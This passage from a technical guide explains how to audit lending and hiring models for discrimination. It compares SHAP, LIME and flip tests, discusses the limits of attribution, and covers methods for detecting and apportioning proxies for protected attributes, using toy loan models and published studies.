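   signed mean = (1/n) × Σ φ

   absolute mean = (1/n) × Σ |φ|

4. Run the flip test: change the protected attribute in each row, leave every other column alone and run the model again. Record the new score minus the old one, and whether the decision changed.
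5. Average the flip results in the same two ways, then compare them with the attribution scores and the group gap.

The first three steps follow Papanikou and colleagues, who explain individual predictions, aggregate the explanations by group and compare the groups. Keeping the groups separate is essential because positive and negative SHAP values can cancel out. Model A, for example, adds 0.2 to the score of everyone with G = 1. The SHAP value of G is +0.10 for people with G = 1 and −0.10 for everyone else, so the signed mean over all applicants is zero even though the model uses G for each of them.

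Each type of average has a blind spot. The absolute mean in Model A is 0.10 in both groups, so it does not show which group benefits. The signed mean fails when the attribute helps some members of a group and hurts others, as in this third loan model:

Model C: score = 0.5 + 0.2 × (2G − 1) × (2I − 1)

Model C gives 0.7 to high earners with G = 1 and low earners with G = 0, and 0.3 to everyone else. Half of each group has a high income, so the mean score is 0.5 in both groups. For a high earner with G = 1, revealing G before income leaves the expected score at 0.5, while revealing it after income raises the expected score from 0.5 to 0.7. Her SHAP value for G is the average of these two changes, 0 and 0.2, which is 0.10. A low earner with G = 1 gets −0.10, so the two values cancel in the signed mean.

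| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in mean score | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Signed mean SHAP of G, people with G = 1 | +0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Signed mean SHAP of G, people with G = 0 | −0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Absolute mean SHAP of G, either group | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Signed mean flip, people with G = 1 | −0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Signed mean flip, people with G = 0 | +0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Absolute mean flip, either group | 0.20 | 0 | 0.40 |
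| Decisions that a flip changes, cut-off at 0.5 | None | None | All |

An auditor who looked only at the gap and the signed means would find no problem with Model C, in which G determines the outcome of every application. The absolute SHAP value reveals the problem but understates it. It is the same in Models A and C, although flipping G moves scores twice as far in Model C. SHAP splits the joint effect of G and income equally between them, while the flip test measures the full effect of changing G.

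Jain, Reddy and Ghosh (2020), in *Biased Models Have Biased Explanations*, propose treating demographic parity as equivalent to an absolute mean SHAP near zero for the protected attribute. Two of the loan models contradict this. Model C has parity at a cut-off of 0.5 despite an absolute mean of 0.10, and Model B has a gap despite an absolute mean of zero. The paper's baseline, a randomly shuffled race column, is more useful. In a model trained to imitate COMPAS, a US tool for predicting reoffending, race had an absolute mean of 0.05, compared with 0.01 for the shuffled column. Since absolute values cannot cancel, even a meaningless column can score a little above zero, and the shuffled column shows roughly how much. This baseline requires training a model on the shuffled column, because shuffling G and rerunning Model A itself would still give 0.10.

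### Flip tests on real models

Opposing effects also cancel in practice. Joshi (2025), in *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms*, ran flip tests on four types of model that predict reoffending, using data from the US National Institute of Justice. For 14,801 Black individuals, changing the recorded race to white changed 392 of the random forest's predictions, 208 in one direction and 184 in the other. The difference between those two counts could easily be due to chance (p = 0.236). With linear discriminant analysis, a linear model, the same change affected 354 predictions, all in one direction. A test of the net effect would not detect the random forest's use of race, even though changing race altered more of its predictions than the linear model's.

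The linear model also shows that direct use of a protected attribute can favour one group while the overall gap favours another. All 354 changes were from a favourable prediction to an unfavourable one, so the model's direct use of race favoured Black individuals. But the model gave them favourable predictions less often than white individuals, by 4.9 percentage points, so its other inputs must have more than offset the direct effect.

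Averages of either kind can also hide a rare but large effect. If G lowered the scores of 1% of applicants by 0.4 and had no effect on the rest, the absolute mean flip would be only 0.004. *Fairness Testing through Extreme Value Theory* (2025) therefore compares the largest flip effects in each group. An auditor can do a simple version by sorting the rows by flip size and reading the top ones.

If the table stores race as several yes/no columns, one per category, the auditor has to change them together in the flip test, or the row will describe someone with two races or none. She should also try every category, because a model may treat only one of them differently.

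*TabChange* (2026) objects that flipping, like shuffling, can create impossible rows. In Adult, which records whether someone is a husband or a wife, flipping sex alone produces female husbands. *TabChange* adjusts related columns where necessary, which makes the rows more realistic but means the test no longer isolates direct use of the protected attribute. If an auditor of Model B changed the postcode flag P along with G, the scores would move by 0.2, although the model never reads G. To test for direct use, she should change the protected column alone, then repeat the calculation on only the rows that remain plausible. An effect that appears only in implausible rows is weak evidence of how the model treats real applicants.

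### How far attributions tracked the gap

Papanikou and colleagues trained random forests to predict incomes above $50,000 on the Adult table from 1994 and on 2023 census data from California and Louisiana. They explained 100 predictions, or 50 for Louisiana, for each group and type of outcome. Besides LIME and SHAP, they used DiCE, which searches for a small set of changes to a row that would reverse the prediction. If DiCE has to change sex more often for women than for men, this suggests that being female makes the model less likely to predict a high income.

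The table gives their results for models that received the protected attribute. The gap is the rate of favourable predictions for men minus the rate for women, or the rate for white people minus the rate for Black people. Among people with favourable predictions, the LIME and SHAP columns give the difference between the same groups, in the same order, in signed mean attribution to sex or race. Among people with unfavourable predictions, the DiCE column shows how much more often, in percentage points, DiCE changed the attribute for women than for men, or for Black people than for white people.

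| Data | Attribute | Gap | LIME | SHAP | DiCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Sex | 0.165 | 0.132 | 0.014 | 43 |
| California | Sex | 0.108 | 0.116 | 0.076 | 10 |
| Louisiana | Sex | 0.256 | 0.216 | 0.194 | 16 |
| Adult | Race | 0.099 | 0.002 | −0.092 | 66 |
| California | Race | 0.137 | 0.030 | 0 | 52 |
| Louisiana | Race | 0.261 | 0.095 | 0.085 | 62 |

LIME ranked the three tables in the same order as the measured gaps, for both sex and race. For sex, SHAP ranked Adult last, although Adult's gap was larger than California's, and DiCE ranked Adult first. For race, SHAP showed no difference in California and a difference in the opposite direction to the measured gap in Adult, even though white people received more favourable predictions in both.

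This doesn't make LIME the best of the three methods, because an attribution to the sex column should measure direct use, while the gap also includes indirect effects through other columns. In Adult, marital status and relationship correlate strongly with sex and were among the most important features, so a large gap and a small attribution to sex can both be correct. The SHAP differences for sex do rank the forests in the same order as the amount each gap shrank when the researchers retrained the forests without the sex column.

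Explaining only favourable predictions also limits the comparison, because the women who received one are not typical of women in the data. In the extreme case, Model A with a cut-off of 0.7 approves nobody with G = 0, so there are no approvals in that group to explain. The first step of the procedure therefore samples refusals as well.

The study also gives a real example of what absolute averaging hides. On Adult, the absolute mean LIME score for sex was almost the same for men and women, but the signed means showed that sex mostly pushed women towards the unfavourable prediction. On COMPAS, men received 22 percentage points fewer favourable predictions than women, and the contributions of sex were negative for men.

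### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general limit on what an attribution score can reveal about a model's behaviour. Their theorem covers every method with two properties:

- Completeness, or additivity: the attributions for a row add up to its score minus the average.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.

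Marginal SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's slope along a path from a baseline row to the row being explained. The theorem does not cover LIME.

The theorem also assumes that the feature varies continuously around the person's own value and that some of the background data lies outside that neighbourhood. The type of model must also be flexible enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside the neighbourhood with straight-line behaviour outside it, as ordinary neural networks are.

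For a model that is a sum of separate functions, the two properties together require a feature's attribution to equal the feature's function at the person's value minus the average of that function over the background data. That average depends partly on people who are very different from her, so two models can differ in how they treat her and similar people and still give her the same attribution.

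In this example, the applicant is 40 years old, and ages in the background data are spread evenly from 20 to 60. The table shows three ways age could enter the score.

| Contribution of age to the score | Value at 40 | Average | SHAP value | Would a small change in age matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 at every age | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | No |
| Rises steadily from 0.3 at 20 to 0.7 at 60 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |
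| 0.5 from 30 to 50, and 0.3 at other ages | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.10 | No |

Around the age of 40, the first two models behave differently despite having the same SHAP value, and the first and third behave identically despite having different ones.

Bilodeau and colleagues express the limit in terms of sensitivity and specificity. Suppose an auditor uses a person's attribution to judge whether the model responds to small changes in a feature. Sensitivity is her chance of detecting a model that responds, and specificity is her chance of clearing one that does not, each measured on the model that is hardest for her. The two add up to 100% if she tosses a coin (50% each) or always answers "it responds" (100% sensitivity and 0% specificity). By the theorem, no rule based only on the attributions can achieve a higher total, and in this sense such rules are "no better than random guessing".

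The result is about the worst case and does not show that attributions mislead on most models people train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied average performance. For one simple family of curves with a randomly drawn coefficient, they proved that the sign of the attribution disagrees with the sign of the model's slope at least a quarter of the time.

They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of them tabular, including one on credit approval. For 20 test rows per dataset, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range to see whether the output was sensitive to the feature and whether raising or lowering the feature would increase the output. They then tried to predict these results from the attributions. Predictions based on SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Those based on LIME and plain gradients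 were sometimes much better on tabular data.

Decision trees do not meet the theorem's second assumption because their output changes in steps. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) prove a related result for trees in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other rows that the person's own prediction leaves possible. SHAP is uninformative for trees of unlimited depth, and no finite number of explanations changes this. It becomes informative if the recipient knows a limit on the depth. Knowing that limit is of limited help with boosted trees, because a sum of hundreds of shallow trees can behave like one very deep tree.

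### Yes/no attributes

These results apply to age, but not to sex or any other attribute the table stores as a yes/no column. Bilodeau and colleagues say their proof would extend to features with "more than a few distinct values", and their experiments left out categorical features. Günther and colleagues also assume continuous features. A yes/no column has only one other value, which the flip test uses, so there are no distant values at which a model could behave differently without affecting the test.

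If the model is a sum of separate functions, one per column, marginal SHAP reliably shows whether the model uses a binary protected attribute G. For a person with G = 1, the SHAP value of G is the difference that G makes to the score times the share of people in the background data with G = 0. If the background data contain both groups, a value of zero means that the model does not use G.

This guarantee fails when the effect of G depends on another feature. Suppose that a lender gives everyone with G = 0 a score of 0.5, regardless of income. People with G = 1 get 0.6 if their income is high and 0.2 if it is low. Consider an applicant with G = 0 and a high income:

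- Flipping G would raise her score from 0.5 to 0.6. Changing her income would do nothing.
- Revealing G first raises the expected score from 0.45 to 0.50. Revealing it after income lowers the expected score from 0.55 to 0.50. The two moves cancel, so the SHAP value of G is 0.
- Revealing income first raises the expected score by 0.10, and revealing it after G has no effect. The SHAP value of income is 0.05.

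For this applicant, SHAP gives all the credit to the input that makes no difference and none to the one that does. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) shows how to build any number of such models with two yes/no features. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that for any odd number of yes/no features from three up, there are models in which a relevant feature scores zero for at least one row. A feature is relevant, roughly, if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values determine the prediction. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) reviews these and similar failures.

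The failure is less serious for an audit of the whole model than for one person's explanation. In the example, G's SHAP value is 0 for every high earner and −0.10 or +0.10 for low earners, so its mean absolute value is 0.05. An auditor who followed the full procedure would notice that the lender uses G, but a high earner who received only her own SHAP values would not.

### Querying the model

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on altered rows until the answer is clear. The question might be whether changing one feature by up to δ can move the score by at least ε. The auditor tries n random values in that range and reports an effect if any of them moves the score. She never raises a false alarm, and her chance of detecting a real effect is:

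1 − (1 − 2ε / (L × δ))^n

L is a limit on how steeply the model's output can change. With L = 1, a 5% change in the feature (δ = 0.05) and a 1% change in the output (ε = 0.01), the bracket equals 0.6, and five runs give a 92% chance of detection. The number of runs needed grows quickly if several features can change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection chance above 90% takes about 20,000 runs.

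A tree model's output can jump, so it has no such limit on steepness and the formula does not apply. But most protected attributes have few possible values, so the auditor can try them all. Testing every whole-number age from 18 to 90 takes 73 runs per applicant. A yes/no attribute needs only one extra run per applicant, which is called the flip test. The flip test shows whether the model uses the attribute directly for each row she tests, though the model could still use it for combinations of inputs that are missing from her sample.

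### Finding the decisions that changed

Flipping a protected attribute can change an applicant's score without changing the decision. In Model A, G has the same absolute SHAP value and the same flip effect for every applicant. With a cut-off of 0.7, flipping G changes the decision for every high earner but no low earners. With a cut-off of 0.5, it changes no decisions. The size of the attribution cannot distinguish these cases because it does not depend on the cut-off.

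*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) found the same problem on real data. Barach trained a logistic regression on Adult as a stand-in for a hiring system, treating an income above $50,000 as advancing to the next stage. Setting sex, race and age group to a common baseline changed 8.0% of the decisions on 14,653 test rows. Barach then tested how well four measures identified the changed decisions. Each figure below is the probability that a measure ranks a randomly chosen changed decision above a randomly chosen unchanged one, so guessing would score 0.5.

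| Measure | Chance of ranking the changed decision higher |
|---|---|
| Size of the score shift when the protected attributes change | 0.963 |
| Closeness to the cut-off | 0.883 |
| Membership of a disadvantaged group | 0.672 |
| Protected attributes' share of the total attribution | 0.265 |

The share of attribution did much worse than guessing. Barach argues that this is because a candidate far below the cut-off can have a large share and still no chance of advancing, while a small contribution can decide the outcome for someone close to it. The study did not test the absolute SHAP value of the protected attribute, which might do better. The score shift's 0.963 is also less impressive than it looks, because the shift determines whether a decision changes. Closeness to the cut-off reached 0.883 without using any information about protected attributes.

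One rejected candidate in the study scored 28.1 out of 100, but would have scored 66.3 and advanced with the protected attributes set to their baseline values. The explanation attributed −9.83 points to sex, −7.16 to age and −4.52 to race. These add up to about 21.5 points of the 38-point difference, because the explanation came from a linear approximation of the model. Barach also changed all three attributes together, so the difference does not isolate the effect of any one. To test whether sex alone caused the rejection, an auditor has to flip only that attribute and compare the new score with the cut-off.

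## Finding proxies for a protected attribute

Model B passes the flip test because changing G never changes its score. But its mean score is still 0.16 higher for people with G = 1, so the other columns must carry information about the group. The auditor next needs to find which of these columns both carry that information and affect the score.

### Association and influence

In *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) define proxy use as occurring when any quantity the model computes is strongly associated with the protected attribute and also influences the output. The quantity need not be a whole column. As the loan models showed, checking only one of these conditions can flag a harmless column.

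An auditor who checks whole columns for both conditions can still raise a false alarm. Suppose a bank serves four postcodes of equal size, two with only white residents and two with only black residents. It approves every applicant from one white postcode and one black postcode and rejects the rest. The postcode column predicts race perfectly and determines every decision, but the bank approves half of each group. The model only uses whether an applicant lives in one of the two approved postcodes, which gives no information about race.

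Comparing outcomes has the opposite weakness, because it can miss a proxy that is being used. In another of the paper's examples, a bank favours white areas but hides this by also offering loans to people who have shown little interest in borrowing. Approval is then unrelated to race, although the bank still uses postcodes as a stand-in for race.

To handle both cases, Datta and colleagues break a model into its parts, such as the questions in a decision tree, and test each part for association and influence. This requires access to the model's code. They tried it on a tree that predicts income on the Adult census data, after removing gender from the inputs. The tree's first question scored high on both. It asks about relationship status, and the possible answers include "husband" and "wife", which reveal gender.

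An auditor with only black-box access can run a simpler version on the columns:

1. Collect rows that record the protected attribute as well as the model's inputs.
2. Measure how well each column predicts the attribute.
3. Replace each column's value with one from a random row and record how often the decision changes, or use the column's marginal SHAP values.
4. List the columns that score high on both measures.
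5. Check how the model uses each listed column, to rule out cases like the four postcodes.

For the second step, Datta and colleagues use normalised mutual information:

association = 1 − [H(X | Z) + H(Z | X)] / H(X, Z)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, X is the quantity under test and Z is the protected attribute. The result is 0 if X and Z are independent and 1 if each determines the other. In the loan data, knowing P leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about G, and knowing G leaves 0.47 bits about P. Their joint entropy is 1.47 bits, so the association is 1 − 0.94 / 1.47 = 0.36. This looks low given that P matches G 90% of the time, so an auditor shouldn't read the scale as a percentage.

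Randomly replacing the values of P changes 25% of Model B's decisions at a cut-off of 0.7 but none at 0.5. At the lower cut-off, P therefore influences the scores but not the decisions.

### Proxies in part of a column

A feature may reveal membership in a protected group at only some of its values. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, simulated a feature with a narrow range in which most people belonged to a group that made up 20% of the population. At the strongest setting, 91% of people in the most revealing tenth of the data were group members, yet the feature's correlation with membership was only 0.02 and its AUC was 0.52. AUC is the chance that a score ranks a random group member above a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

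Sharma's alternative is to split the column into regions, find the region with the highest share of group members and compare that share with a threshold:

T = B × π / (1 − π + B × π)

π is the group's share of the population. B is the strength of evidence the auditor requires, expressed as the factor by which the region raises the odds of membership. The formula sets the same standard of evidence for rare and common groups. A fixed threshold of 95% would require a factor of 19 for a group that makes up half of the population, but about 614 for a group that makes up 3%.

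On the Adult dataset, the test identified "husband" as a proxy for male and "wife" as a proxy for female. It also flagged China, India and Vietnam as countries of birth that indicate the category "Asian-Pacific Islander". Mutual information ranked the United States above all three because it gives higher scores to common values.

Whether the test flags P depends on the choice of B. In the loan data, 90% of people with P = 1 have G = 1, which raises the odds from 1 to 9. Sharma uses B = 19 in one experiment, which gives a threshold of 0.95 and would clear P, and B = 3 in another, which gives a threshold of 0.75 and would flag it. Regulators have not set a number. Sharma works for the lending company Upstart, which funded the research and has applied for patents on the method, so the company has an interest in where such thresholds are set. The test also covers only association, so an auditor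 still has to check influence.

### Removing the attribute's trace from the other columns

Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, measure how much a model depends on an attribute through all the columns that reveal it. Their procedure changes the data and leaves the model alone:

1. Choose the attribute to remove, such as sex.
2. For each other column, compare the distribution of values in each group.
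3. Move the values until every group has the same distribution, changing them as little as possible.
4. Run the existing model on the altered rows.
5. Record the drop in accuracy, or the share of predictions that changed.

With two groups and a numerical column, step 3 moves each person's value halfway toward the value at the same percentile in the other group. For example, a woman at the 30th percentile of women's incomes gets an income halfway between the 30th percentiles for women and men. She keeps her rank among women, so the column keeps much of its other information.

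In the loan data, P is 1 for 90% of one group and 10% of the other, so the procedure moves both to 50%. This changes P for 40% of people and shifts their Model B scores by 0.2 each. The gap in mean score falls from 0.16 to 0. If Model B's scores were exactly right, its mean squared error would rise by 0.4 × 0.2² = 0.016. These changes measure how much Model B depends on G, even though G is not one of its inputs.

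Adler and colleagues tested the method on 6,000 artificial rows with three columns that held the same information: the row number, twice the row number and minus the row number. A decision tree used only the first. A direct audit, the randomisation method of Andreas Henelius and colleagues, found no influence from the other two columns. After the indirect audit removed either of them, 53% of the tree's predictions stayed the same, close to the 50% that stayed the same after it removed the column the tree used.

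The difference also appeared on the Adult dataset. In the direct audit of a decision tree, randomising sex or race left essentially all predictions unchanged, but removing the traces of sex from the other columns changed 13% of predictions, and removing those of race changed 8%.

The total doesn't show which column is responsible, but the auditor can find out by altering one column at a time. The accuracy-based score is unreliable for poor models. On a German credit dataset of 1,000 people, its ranking was noisy but became much more stable when the researchers counted changed predictions instead. The procedure also treats each column separately, so it can leave behind information that exists only in combinations of columns.

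### Adding the attribute to conditional SHAP

An auditor can also add the protected attribute as an extra input that the model ignores, then compute its conditional SHAP value. In Model B, this value was 0.04 for G. A positive value doesn't show which input is the proxy.

A score of zero does not clear the model. Mougan, State and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Demographic Parity*, give a counterexample, which works as follows in a lending setting. A column X takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often, and the protected group consists of everyone with −2 or 2. The model is:

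score = 0.5 + 0.1 × X

For example, a lender's model might give members of the protected group scores of 0.3 or 0.7 and everyone else 0.4 or 0.6, with each group split evenly between its two scores. Both groups average 0.5, so learning someone's group doesn't change their expected score, and the conditional SHAP value of group membership is zero for everyone. But with a cut-off of 0.65, the lender approves half of the protected group and nobody else. Conditional SHAP detects differences in average scores, but these groups differ only in spread.

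### The Equal Treatment test

Mougan and colleagues propose comparing the whole distribution of SHAP values between groups. If a model treats two groups alike, they argue, nobody should be able to tell from the SHAP values which group a person belongs to. The test has five steps:

1. Split the data into three parts and train the model on the first. If the model already exists, two parts are enough.
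2. Compute SHAP values for the second part, leaving out those of the protected column if the model has one.
3. Train a second model, the inspector, to predict the protected group from these SHAP values.
4. Measure the inspector's AUC on the third part and test whether it is above 0.5 by more than chance would explain.
5. Look at which SHAP values the inspector relies on. These point to the proxies.

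The test doesn't require a record of who repaid, so an auditor can run it before a model's predictions affect anyone. In Model B, the SHAP value of P is +0.10 when P = 1 and −0.10 when P = 0. For a random pair with one person from each group, the inspector ranks them correctly with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and gives them the same score with probability 0.18. Ties count as half, so the AUC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. For the bank with four postcodes, the SHAP values have the same distribution in both groups and the AUC is 0.5, so the test avoids that false alarm.

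Model A also gets 0.5, although it uses G directly, because step 2 leaves out the SHAP values of G. The Equal Treatment test therefore cannot replace the flip test. The AUC also does not measure how much a proxy matters. If P were worth 0.002 in Model B instead of 0.2, a well-trained inspector would still reach 0.90. An auditor should report the size of the SHAP values next to the AUC.

In a simulation with 10,000 rows, Mougan and colleagues trained boosted trees on three features, one of which correlated with the protected attribute. The inspector's AUC rose with the correlation when the outcome depended on that feature, and stayed near 0.5 when it didn't. An inspector given the raw features instead of SHAP values raised a false alarm in the second case, because it could predict the group from the correlated feature even though the outcome didn't depend on it.

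They then ran the test on US census data from California, with four prediction tasks and nine pairs of racial groups for each. For comparison, they used another inspector to infer the group from the model's predictions alone. The table shows some of the results, averaged over 100 random samples. "Other" and "Mixed" are census categories.

| Task | Groups | AUC from SHAP values | AUC from predictions |
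|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Asian and Other | 0.794 | 0.709 |
| Income above $50,000 | White and Black | 0.613 | 0.570 |
| Employment | Other and Black | 0.744 | 0.524 |
| Commute over 20 minutes | Asian and Black | 0.677 | 0.502 |
| Same address a year ago | Asian and Mixed | 0.753 | 0.511 |

The AUC from SHAP values was higher than the AUC from predictions in all 36 comparisons. In 16 of them, the AUC from predictions was below 0.55, which Mougan and colleagues treat as no violation of demographic parity. On the income task, when they assigned people to groups at random, the AUC was 0.501. Education was a strong proxy in the income model, and weekly working hours mattered less.

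These results show that the test detects differences that the predictions hide, but the AUC is higher partly because of how SHAP values are defined. A prediction is the sum of its SHAP values plus a constant, so the SHAP values contain all the information in the prediction and more. A model may favour a group through one column and penalise it through another, and the two effects cancel out in the prediction. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* treats this as discrimination because the model still applies different logic to each group. But a high AUC can also come from a column that most people would accept, such as education in a hiring model, so almost any accurate model of an unequal society will fail the test to some degree.

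The choice of inspector affected the result more than the choice of attribution method. For one boosted-tree model, the AUC ranged from 0.634 with a decision tree as inspector to 0.821 with logistic regression. A result near 0.5 from a weak inspector is therefore poor evidence of equal treatment. On the simulated data, LIME gave similar AUCs to SHAP but was less stable and much slower. Marginal and conditional SHAP gave almost identical AUCs on the census tasks (0.736438 and 0.736439 for income), but the model and the inspector were both linear, so this is little evidence about boosted trees.

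### Proxies formed by several columns

Several weak proxies can combine into a strong one. Suppose the lender replaces P with nine yes/no columns, each of which matches G for 70% of people, with independent errors. A yes in any one column multiplies the odds of membership by only 2.3, so all nine would pass Sharma's test at B = 3. But a majority vote of the nine matches G for 90% of people, as often as P does. If the model gave each column a weight of 0.05, the gap in mean score would be 9 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.18, larger than in Model B.

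In an extreme case, each column reveals nothing by itself. Mougan and colleagues construct one from two independent yes/no columns, with a protected group made up of the people for whom the two are equal. A lending version is:

score = 0.5 + 0.2 × X1 − 0.2 × X2

Suppose a model uses two columns and gives everyone in the protected group a score of 0.5 and everyone else 0.3 or 0.7. Neither column nor its SHAP values correlate with the group, but the two columns together determine it. The procedure of Adler and colleagues would change nothing, because each column already has the same distribution in both groups. The Equal Treatment test also fails if its inspector is a logistic regression, which can only take a weighted sum of the two SHAP values and gets an AUC of 0.5. A decision tree that splits on one column and then the other can separate the groups perfectly. An auditor should therefore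 try at least one inspector that can model interactions between columns.

Redundant columns can also hide a proxy by splitting its attribution. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) reports an experiment that added an exact copy of each feature used by a malware detector. In theory, each original should have lost half of its attribution. With XGBoost, a boosted-tree program, some groups of features lost more than 80% while others briefly gained, and accuracy stayed the same. An auditor who checks only columns above an attribution threshold could therefore miss a proxy recorded in two columns.

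She can guard against this by adding up each person's SHAP values across related columns before averaging. She can also train one classifier to predict the protected attribute from all of the model's inputs and another to predict it from the SHAP values. If only the first succeeds, the inputs reveal the group but the model probably makes little use of that information. If both succeed, she can remove several columns at a time from the second classifier to see which combination it relies on.

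### When a proxy is legitimate

Whether a proxy is acceptable depends heavily on law and custom. Datta and colleagues note that US courts have not treated voluntary characteristics such as hairstyle as proxies, even when they correlate strongly with race. A model that they trained on Japanese credit data without gender first checked whether the applicant had a job. Employment was weakly associated with gender (0.020), and a lender could defend it as relevant to repayment.

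Predictive value alone is a weak reason to keep a feature, because a proxy for a protected attribute can predict well for the wrong reason. In *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022) point out that a company could claim business necessity for any feature that improves its predictions. They also show that dropping a protected column can shift its influence to correlated columns.

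The loan example shows the difference. Suppose the recorded outcomes follow Model A's formula, so that G affects them and P does not. A lender who trains on P and income, without G, gets:

score = 0.22 + 0.4 × I + 0.16 × P

P now has a weight of 0.16, entirely because it is correlated with G. If the outcomes follow Model B's formula instead, P has a weight of 0.2 whether or not G is in the table. An auditor with outcome data can tell these cases apart by comparing people of the same group and income. Those with P = 1 and P = 0 repay equally often in the first case, while their repayment rates differ by 20 percentage points in the second.

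The Federal Reserve's definition of a proxy, as Sharma describes it, covers only the first case, in which a feature predicts the outcome solely through its association with the group. Sharma objects that this ties the definition to one prediction task and requires outcome labels. The stricter alternative, judging a column by how well it reveals the group, would also catch features that lenders widely accept. Credit scores, for example, differ between demographic groups, but the industry doesn't regard them as unlawful proxies. Sharma suggests setting B by reference to the strength of such accepted features, which makes current practice the standard.

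*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) proposes tests of proxy capacity and proxy use to identify algorithms that discriminate directly. In the EU, direct discrimination generally has no business-necessity defence, while indirect discrimination can be justified, so how a proxy is classified may decide the case. A US law article, *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions*, suggests that lawmakers could gradually develop caps on how much proxy power a variable may have. A cap would give auditors a clear rule, but it would treat both versions of P above the same way.

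The repayment comparison seems the most useful starting point because it distinguishes a column with its own predictive value from one that only acts as a proxy for the group. But it depends on the outcome data, and if past discrimination shaped those outcomes, a biased column can appear to predict them fairly.

### When nobody recorded the protected attribute

All of these methods need the protected attribute for at least some rows. Lenders often don't have it, so they commonly estimate race from surnames and addresses using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which gives each person a probability of belonging to each group.

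Errors in these estimates usually make proxies look weaker. Suppose the estimated probability that G = 1 is 0.9 for everyone who really has G = 1 and 0.1 for everyone else. Among people with P = 1, the average estimate is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, although 90% of them have G = 1. Sharma corrects for this by lowering the threshold:

adjusted threshold = T × μ1 + (1 − T) × μ0

μ1 and μ0 are the average estimates for true members and non-members. At B = 3, the threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

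The correction assumes that the errors are unrelated to the column under test. This assumption fails for P, because BISG uses addresses and P is a postcode flag. Part of any association between P and the estimated group would come from the estimation method. Estimating the group from surnames alone would avoid this circularity but would be less accurate.

A better solution is to ask a sample of applicants for the attribute and keep the answers away from the lending model. The auditor needs some true labels anyway to measure μ1 and μ0. The sample can be small for a proxy as strong as P. With 100 randomly chosen people who have P = 1, the standard error of the 90% share is 3 percentage points. Rare groups and weak proxies need far larger samples, and if many people decline to answer, the people who answer may not be typical.

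## Splitting a group gap among the features

Once an auditor knows which columns might act as proxies, she can ask how much of the group gap passes through each one. SHAP values suit this question because they add up: an applicant's score is the average score plus her SHAP values. If the auditor averages within each group and subtracts one group from the other, the average score cancels out:

gap = Σ [mean φ(j) for G = 1 − mean φ(j) for G = 0], summed over every feature j

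The bracketed term for feature j is that feature's share of the gap. *Demographic Parity Inspector* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) credits this split to a 2020 workshop paper by Scott Lundberg, one of the inventors of SHAP.

In Model B, the marginal SHAP value of the postcode flag P is +0.10 when P = 1 and −0.10 when P = 0. Among people with G = 1, 90% have P = 1, so their mean SHAP value for P is 0.9 × 0.10 − 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.08.

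| Feature | Mean SHAP, G = 1 | Mean SHAP, G = 0 | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P | 0.08 | −0.08 | 0.16 |
| I | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0.08 | −0.08 | 0.16 |

P receives the whole gap. Income has the largest SHAP values but receives none of the gap, because its positive and negative values cancel within each group. Conditional SHAP shares would also add up to 0.16, but P and G would each receive 0.08, even though Model B does not use G.

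The choice of background data matters less for splitting a group gap than for explaining individual predictions. Changing the background can move P's attribution for one applicant from 0.02 to 0.18, but it moves P's attribution for every applicant by the same amount, so the difference between the groups stays at 0.16. This holds for any model that adds up a separate function of each feature. If features interact, the background can change each feature's share of the gap.

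These shares divide a gap in mean scores. To divide a gap in approval rates, the auditor computes SHAP values for the decision, coded as 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. At a cut-off of 0.7, Model B approves only high earners with P = 1, and P again accounts for the whole gap of 0.40. At a cut-off of 0.5, the decision depends on income alone and every share is zero.

### Other measures of the gap

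Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning*, make the fairness measure itself the quantity that SHAP shares out. They multiply each person's score by a weight that depends on her true group:

weight = 1 / Pr(G = 1) for people with G = 1, and −1 / Pr(G = 0) for people with G = 0

The average of the weighted scores equals the gap in mean scores between the groups. The method then computes SHAP values for the weighted score and averages them over everyone. In the loan data, the weights are +2 and −2, so someone with G = 1 and P = 1 contributes 2 × 0.10 = 0.20 to P's share. Averaging these contributions over the four combinations of G and P gives P a share of 0.16.

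This matches the previous answer, as it always will for this measure, because a person's weight stays fixed while her features are hidden or revealed and so only multiplies her SHAP values. The weighted version has the advantage of extending to other definitions of fairness. For equalized odds, Begley and colleagues average only over people with the same outcome and use each group's share of those people in the weights.

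The shares can then be very different. With a cut-off of 0.5, Model A has a gap of about −0.08 among applicants who would repay. The decision depends only on income, so income receives this entire gap, although it had no share of the gap in mean scores.

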